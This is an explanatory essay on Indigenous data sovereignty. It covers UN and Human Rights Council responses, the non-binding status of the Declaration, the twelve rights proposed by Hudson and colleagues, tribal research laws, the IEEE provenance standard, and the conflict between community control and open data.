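On artificial intelligence, the Expert Mechanism gives examples of harm and benefit. In India, a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi communities because it ignored collective ownership. In New Zealand, supermarkets' facial recognition systems have misidentified Māori shoppers, while the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has built its own language tools. The experts advise states and companies to respect free, prior and informed consent, invest in AI projects led by Indigenous Peoples, and apply Indigenous data governance to data that generative AI systems use. They also want states to hold AI producers and users accountable for violating intellectual property rights. The draft went further, calling for strict regulations requiring AI systems to recognise and accommodate Indigenous data. The final study omits that sentence but keeps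 the general request for data sovereignty laws.

In the UN study, the experts mention the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's list of twelve rights in only one sentence. They recommend that states and companies apply the CARE Principles, or a people's own framework where one exists. The study therefore supports the paper's general claim without endorsing its list.

### What the Human Rights Council did

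The UN Human Rights Council responded in a resolution at its autumn 2025 session. The preamble of the revised draft, *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025), dated 6 October, takes note of the study and encourages states to "consider implementing" its advice. A separate paragraph encourages states and companies to create spaces for Indigenous Peoples to take part in developing AI, if they choose to. UN Geneva (2025) lists a resolution on human rights and Indigenous Peoples among those the Council adopted. According to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council*, states rejected no texts at that session and adopted none of the written amendments.

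The Council only encouraged governments to consider Advice No. 18, which is weak support for a right to control data because a government can consider the advice without acting on it. A year earlier, the Council had encouraged states to collect and publish separate figures on Indigenous Peoples, which they can do while keeping full control of the figures.

### Whether it matters that the Declaration is not binding

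Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that join it, the Declaration does not bind even the states that voted for it, so a community cannot normally win a case against a university or a ministry by citing Article 31 alone. This matters especially in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, where the data sovereignty movement is strongest. In 2007, 144 states voted for the Declaration and these four voted against it. All four had reversed their position by the end of 2010, but their support did not make the Declaration a treaty.

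Advocates can reply that the rights are inherent and need no treaty. In practice, this argument helps mainly where an Indigenous government has its own laws and courts, and those courts have jurisdiction over the data holder.

Treaties with Indigenous nations, where they exist, are a stronger basis for the rights than the Declaration. The Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi guarantees chiefs authority over their *taonga*, so the Māori charter's use of that word for data has legal significance. But New Zealand's courts have generally enforced the Treaty only where a statute refers to it. Like the Declaration, the historic treaties in North America don't mention data, so rights in data have to be inferred from them. Many peoples, including those of Australia, never had a treaty with the state.

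The Nagoya Protocol does bind its parties, which must take measures, in line with their domestic law, so that researchers and companies obtain a community's consent or involvement before using its traditional knowledge of genetic resources, and share the benefits with that community. These requirements closely match the rights to consent and to benefit, but they cover only a small class of data. The Protocol does not cover human genetic material, so it would not have applied to the Havasupai blood samples. When the 2023 paper appeared, none of the three countries where its authors worked had joined the Protocol.

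The most promising reply is that national statutes can give courts law to apply. Canada's United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, passed in 2021, requires the federal government, working with Indigenous peoples, to take all measures necessary to make federal law consistent with the Declaration. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the Act had incorporated the Declaration into the country's positive law, though judges still have to decide what that means in particular cases.

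The Canadian Act largely answers the objection that the Declaration is only soft law, at least for federal matters. But a judge applying the Act to a health database would still have to decide whether articles that never mention data give a people control over it. Provinces also run most hospitals and universities, and by 2023 British Columbia was the only one that had passed a comparable law. Only a statute that deals directly with data, as recommended in Advice No. 18, would settle the matter.

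Canada has so far relied on policy. Citing the government's submission, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reports that a working group of all federal departments and agencies coordinates work on Indigenous data sovereignty under the Act's action plan. The federal data strategy for 2023–2026 also makes Indigenous data sovereignty a priority. Canada is listed as a sponsor of the Council's 2025 resolution.

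New Zealand has moved the other way on the Declaration. In their coalition agreement of November 2023, the National and New Zealand First parties confirmed that their government did not recognise it as having any binding legal effect. Davis describes international law in much the same way, but the parties also signalled that the government had no plans for an act like Canada's. New Zealand was not listed as a sponsor in 2025, although a state can support a resolution without sponsoring it. Māori experts have designed a data governance model for the whole public service. However, Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori organisation that published the model, told the Expert Mechanism that government agencies had made little use of it.

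Chile has no legislation that protects Indigenous data as a collective right, and Honduras has no specific rules to ensure that Indigenous Peoples can obtain data. The Expert Mechanism's national examples include ethics codes, census consultations and government strategies, but no national law that gives a people control over data about itself.

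## What the paper asks of research institutions and funders, and what has followed

Without national laws on Indigenous data, the twelve rights depend mostly on organisations choosing to respect them. Hudson and colleagues expect organisations to adopt the list "in a similar way to a consumer code of rights". For each use of data, a university or museum would decide which of the rights it can recognise. Communities could then ask the organisation how it is meeting those rights.

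A consumer code normally tells people what treatment to expect and where to complain. New Zealand has had one for health and disability services since 1996, with ten rights and a commissioner who handles complaints. Hudson and colleagues propose no commissioner, complaints procedure or penalty. A community that gets a poor answer from an organisation can publicise it or refuse to work with that organisation again. That threatens a researcher who needs permission to collect more samples, but not an archive that already holds the material it needs.

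Data users have a duty to know about the rights even if the community lacks the staff or money to exercise them, so a university can't excuse itself by saying that nobody asked. Data users also have to "make space for those rights to be realized". Hudson and colleagues don't explain what this means when nobody in the community has time to reply. The cautious course would be to postpone anything irreversible, such as public release.

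### Five kinds of action

Hudson and colleagues admit that it may take time to work out how to put each right into practice, but they don't want organisations to wait. They suggest talking to communities about five kinds of action: acknowledgment, attribution, authorship, access and authority.

Acknowledgment is the mildest form of recognition. Land acknowledgments, statements that an institution or event is on a particular people's land, have been used for twenty years in Canada and Australia and are becoming common in the United States. Researchers often thank Indigenous communities in reports, but less often in journal articles. Attribution is more specific, crediting a community as the source of particular knowledge or recording the permit it gave. Authorship lasts longer because the names stay with the work wherever others cite it, even after copyright has expired. Some journals now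 require articles with Indigenous content to have Indigenous authors, but an Indigenous author may come from a different people than the one in the article and have no authority to speak for them.

The community and the data holder sign an agreement on who may access the data and on what terms, much as companies do with commercially sensitive data. Authority means the community keeps making decisions throughout the project and afterwards, including about products derived from the data.

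An institution can offer the first three without giving up any control. The Havasupai could have been thanked in all 23 publications traced to their blood samples and still been unable to stop any of them. Only access agreements and authority limit what a researcher can do, so an organisation that stops at authorship has not addressed most of the twelve rights.

The paper's main example of attribution is the Local Contexts label, which names the custodians of a recording or data set. According to the Indigenous Land & Data Stewards Lab's *Recently published guidance on implementing the CARE Principles*, a label stays with the data and their catalogue record at every later stage. But the label is a notice and does not itself prevent downloads. Some repositories are still learning how to display the labels. *Empowering Indigenous Communities in Data Governance Through Local Contexts* describes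 a plan by Ocean Networks Canada, which runs ocean observatories, to test them with its own data and a "mock community".

### Measures for data holders, and the gap for funders

Hudson and colleagues want to use paperwork that researchers already have to complete. In Canada, for example, institutions must have a research data strategy and projects need a data management plan, which sets out how researchers will collect, store and share data. They would add community-led evaluation and reporting to the plan and the project's timetable. They ask agencies that collect data to pay for ways for communities to inspect the collections. They also want researchers to store data with provenance metadata, a record of where the data came from, and to disclose whether others will be able to use the data later, who those users are, and where the data will be kept.

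Hudson and colleagues mention funders only once, saying that community-led evaluation could "better inform funders of where to direct their money". They don't ask funders to require anything of applicants. In June 2023 the Udall Center reported a broader hope that researchers, institutions and funding organisations would eventually encode the rights, but didn't say how.

This gap is surprising because funders can enforce conditions that a community can't. Genome Canada's *Data Release and Resource Sharing Plan 2025* requires applicants to submit a data management plan. The funder releases money only after approving that data management plan and writing it into the terms of the award, and staff then monitor compliance. A funder could use the same check to establish who will govern Indigenous data before a project starts.

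One New Zealand funder, Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, has taken a gentler approach. In its 2026 *NPM Māori Data Sovereignty Guidance*, it asks grant applicants whether the community has its own data plan, where they will store the data, and what could happen to it when the project ends, instead of the usual destruction. Storage in New Zealand is "strongly preferred". The questions resemble those an organisation would ask itself under a consumer code, but applicants don't have to answer them all.

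In June 2023, a month after the paper appeared, *Indigenous Data Governance & Universities Communiqué* (Prehn, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2023) made clearer demands of universities. It called on them to identify the Indigenous data that they and their research partners hold, train their staff, and provide enough resources for Indigenous Peoples to govern the data on their own terms. Four of its eight authors, including Hudson and Carroll, had also co-written the paper on the twelve rights. The demand to identify data is probably the most useful, because a community can't reclaim a collection it doesn't know exists.

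### A hypothetical deposit of genomic data

Hudson and colleagues don't work through a case from start to finish. Suppose, hypothetically, that a university botanist wants to sequence a medicinal shrub that grows on a community's land. She plans to deposit the genomes in an open repository, along with the coordinates of each plant. The rights could change her project as follows:

| Stage | Her original plan | What changes |
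|---|---|---|
| Grant application | She promises public release of all data | She asks the community before applying, budgets for its reviewers, and leaves the terms of release open |
| Fieldwork | She obtains the permits that state law requires | The community also decides, and may allow sequencing but refuse any recording of medicinal uses |
| Analysis | She describes the shrub in scientific terms only | The community decides whether its own name and account of the plant appear |
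| Deposit | Genomes and coordinates become public | The public record shows the provenance and any label, while the community decides who can obtain the genomes and coordinates |
| Publication | She thanks "local people" | The community checks the draft and receives attribution or authorship |
| Reuse | Anyone downloads the data without telling the community | The repository keeps a record of users, and a drug company must negotiate a share of any profit |

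The community might release the genomes and withhold only the coordinates, so that collectors can't strip the site. Other botanists would then lose little. The grant application stage matters most, because if the botanist has already promised her funder full public release, she can't negotiate with the community over what to withhold.

Some difficulties would remain even if she did everything in the table. If three communities use the shrub, she has to find out whose consent she needs. The shrub may also grow beside a public road fifty kilometres away, where another laboratory can collect it and publish the genome. Restrictions on the first data set would then still protect the locations and the community's knowledge of the plant, but would do little to control the genetic information.

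### Research laws of 26 Indigenous Peoples

Several of these steps are already law in some Indigenous nations in the United States. Garba, Sterling and colleagues (2023), in *Indigenous Peoples and research*, drew on an earlier analysis of research legislation and policy from 26 nations. They used publicly available documents, kept the nations anonymous when citing particular rules, and left out the Indian Health Service's review boards because it is a federal agency. Twelve of the eighteen authors had also worked on the list of twelve rights, so the study is not an independent test of it.

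All the documents required researchers to get authorisation, such as a permit or licence. Garba and colleagues also cite rules from various nations that require researchers to report on progress, submit findings for review before publication, give notice of commercial plans, and return samples and data when the project ends. These rules cover much of the 2023 list's rights to consent, refuse, reclaim and benefit.

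They also have penalties, which the list lacks. A nation can expel researchers, bar them from returning, and report them to their funders and licensing bodies. Some laws allow fines, jail, and court orders that stop a study or prevent a sponsor from funding more research with the community. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that tribal courts generally have no criminal jurisdiction over non-Indians, so a university researcher may worry more about a complaint to a funder than about jail.

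The United States recognised 574 Indigenous nations when the study appeared in 2023, so a sample of 26 with public documents can't show how common such laws are. A study of legal texts also doesn't show whether researchers obey them. Garba and colleagues found that most of the documents took approaches from around 2000, when the main concern was genetics, and may need revision for big data and open data. They obtained most of the documents from websites run by outsiders, and some links have since stopped working, so a researcher who accepts the duty to know a community's rights may struggle to find its rules.

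Garba and colleagues want universities to require compliance with Indigenous permits, including for research outside Indigenous lands. They also want institutions to go beyond special ethics guidelines and build Indigenous control into contracts, metadata fields, repository policies and funding requirements. These details are more useful to an administrator than the 2023 list because they identify the documents that need to change.

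There is a little evidence that written agreements help. *Good data relations key to Indigenous research sovereignty*, a case study from Nunatsiavut, an Inuit region in Labrador, found that researchers who reported having research agreements returned their results more frequently, and often before publication. But researchers who sign agreements may be more conscientious to begin with.

### The provenance standard

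When the 2023 paper appeared, engineers and Indigenous scholars were already drafting a technical standard that would help put the right to association into practice. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards technology companies use worldwide, published it on 14 November 2025 as IEEE 2890-2025. Carroll chaired the working group. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025) sets out common parameters for recording Indigenous Peoples' relationships to data, including information that helps them take part in decisions about how the data are used in future.

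People who hold data should record which people and place the data are connected to, and embed that information digitally. IEEE also gives guidance on when, where and in what format to disclose it. The aim is for databases to use compatible fields, so that the information is kept when data are transferred between them. Carroll said in the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify* (2025) that provenance should also show how data have moved and possibly changed over time. The standard applies to historical collections as well as new data, and the institute said the standard would be free to read for at least a year.

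Lydia Jennings, a soil scientist and co-author of the 2023 paper, found examples of the problem it addresses in soil databases and plant collections. A record might identify a sample as culturally significant to Native Americans without naming the nation, and credit only the scientist who collected it. Nobody could tell from such a record which community to consult.

An IEEE recommended practice describes what people should do, so a repository has to follow it only if a law, contract or funder requires it. A complete provenance record does not give a community any power over the data, although honest users can learn from it whom to ask.

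The standard covers artificial intelligence more fully than the 2023 paper does. Hudson and colleagues mention AI only once, when they observe that demand for more diverse data sets "for both AI and genomics" is becoming an important issue. That remark explains why outsiders want Indigenous data, but the paper has no specific rules for training AI systems. The drafters of the standard extended the term "data actors" to devices, applications and algorithms. They made the people or companies in charge responsible for how these handle data, including recording provenance, so that a community has someone to approach.

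The organisers of a February 2026 webinar on the standard approved each registration by hand because an AI bot had recorded one of their earlier webinars and posted it on an AI podcast site without anyone's consent, according to the Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard*. Provenance records would not have stopped the bot, and they would be of little help with an AI model if its developers discarded them while assembling the training data.

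### Adoption and citation

As of late 2026, no university, journal or funder appears to have adopted the twelve rights by name, in the sense of writing them into its own policy and letting communities hold it to them. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's page on the rights refers readers to the article and lists no adopters. In November 2025, two and a half years after the list came out, Carroll still spoke of an "absence of policies enshrining" Indigenous data sovereignty at research institutions and at the national level in the United States (Baker, 2025, *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*).

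Other scholars do cite the paper. In August 2025 Alec Calac and Timothy Mackey published *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* in *npj Digital Medicine*. They screened 371 articles and included 41, including the 2023 paper. They summarised it as giving communities the right to know who has access to their data and to define how others use them, "among other rights". But the five frameworks they selected as putting Indigenous data sovereignty into practice included CARE and OCAP, not the twelve rights. Garba and colleagues cite the list as one source of rights but organise their analysis around CARE. The UN experts' 2025 study also mentions the list but recommends CARE.

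Universities tend to use the older principles too. Carleton University's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* requires researchers to store Indigenous data in line with the OCAP, CARE and FAIR principles, the TRUST principles for repositories, and the principles of the community concerned. Curtin University's *Indigenous data* refers researchers to CARE, to the main Australian ethics code, and to the principles of Maiam nayri Wingara, an Australian data sovereignty group.

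Even Hudson and his co-authors have continued to promote CARE. Jennings led work on new guidelines for scholarly publishing, which Dartmouth announced in September 2026 in *New Guidelines Created for Publishing Indigenous Data*. Hudson, Carroll and Jane Anderson, another co-author of the 2023 paper, helped lead the project. The Udall Center says more than 125 scholars, publishers, editors and metadata experts took part. The guidelines ask journals to include Indigenous reviewers, credit communities properly and help Indigenous authors with publishing fees. The announcement presents them as a way to implement CARE and doesn't mention the twelve rights.

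CARE came out four years earlier and is easier to remember. University lawyers may also be more comfortable endorsing principles than acknowledging rights, though there is no direct evidence of this. An organisation can still respect several of the rights without citing the list. For example, a repository that follows the IEEE standard does much of what the right to association requires.

Henry, Gabel and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada*, point out that researchers have applied OCAP, a well-known framework, to Inuit and Métis data, although it is only for First Nations. They present separate principles for the Métis of Saskatchewan, who don't live on reserves and often belong to several communities at once. In principle, the twelve rights avoid this problem because each people can amend them, but a university still has to ask which people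 it is dealing with.

### The conflict with open data

Community control of data can make research harder. A biologist comparing four hundred species may leave out those whose data need a separate request, and the results then won't cover the places those species come from. Other scientists also need data to check published findings, and a community could refuse them access. Nobody seems to have measured how much reuse or checking would be lost.

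The usual reply is that CARE complements FAIR and does not replace it. *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources*, a 2026 article from a field with no particular stake in the dispute, supports this view by explaining that FAIR includes stating the conditions for accessing protected data. A data set can therefore appear in a public catalogue, in a standard format, while a community decides who may download it.

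This works for FAIR but not for open data in the strict sense. *The State of Open Data* quotes a definition of open data as data that can be "freely used, reused, and redistributed by anyone, anytime, anywhere". The chapter describes this aim as in direct tension with Indigenous peoples' right to decide what to share. If a community can refuse a use, its data are not open in this sense, however good the metadata.

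Verification is harder to reconcile with community control than reuse is. An outside scientist could check a result under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps on a computer that the community controls. But some of the laws Garba and colleagues studied let a nation decide which findings researchers may release and to whom. Reviewers who know the place can catch mistakes. If they can also block an accurate but unwelcome result, readers can't tell what is missing from the published record. An agreement could separate the two powers by letting the community correct errors and remove sensitive details, while requiring the article to disclose that something was withheld.

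Open release also has disadvantages for communities. Calac and Mackey recount a case described by the historian Joanna Radin, in which data on diabetes among the Pima of the American Southwest were used to train algorithms to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The Pima had no say in this use and got no benefit from it, though it had no obvious victim and may have helped New Yorkers.

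Indigenous control of data may also make more data available to science, if people are more willing to take part once they know what will happen to their information. Randall Akee, an economist who helped draft the IEEE standard, hopes it will have this effect. By contrast, grantees of the US government's All of Us health research programme began recruiting in areas with large Native populations without first consulting tribal governments. After tribal advisers became involved, the programme paused active recruitment of Native participants and barred nationwide access to their data until it had worked out how to govern that data.
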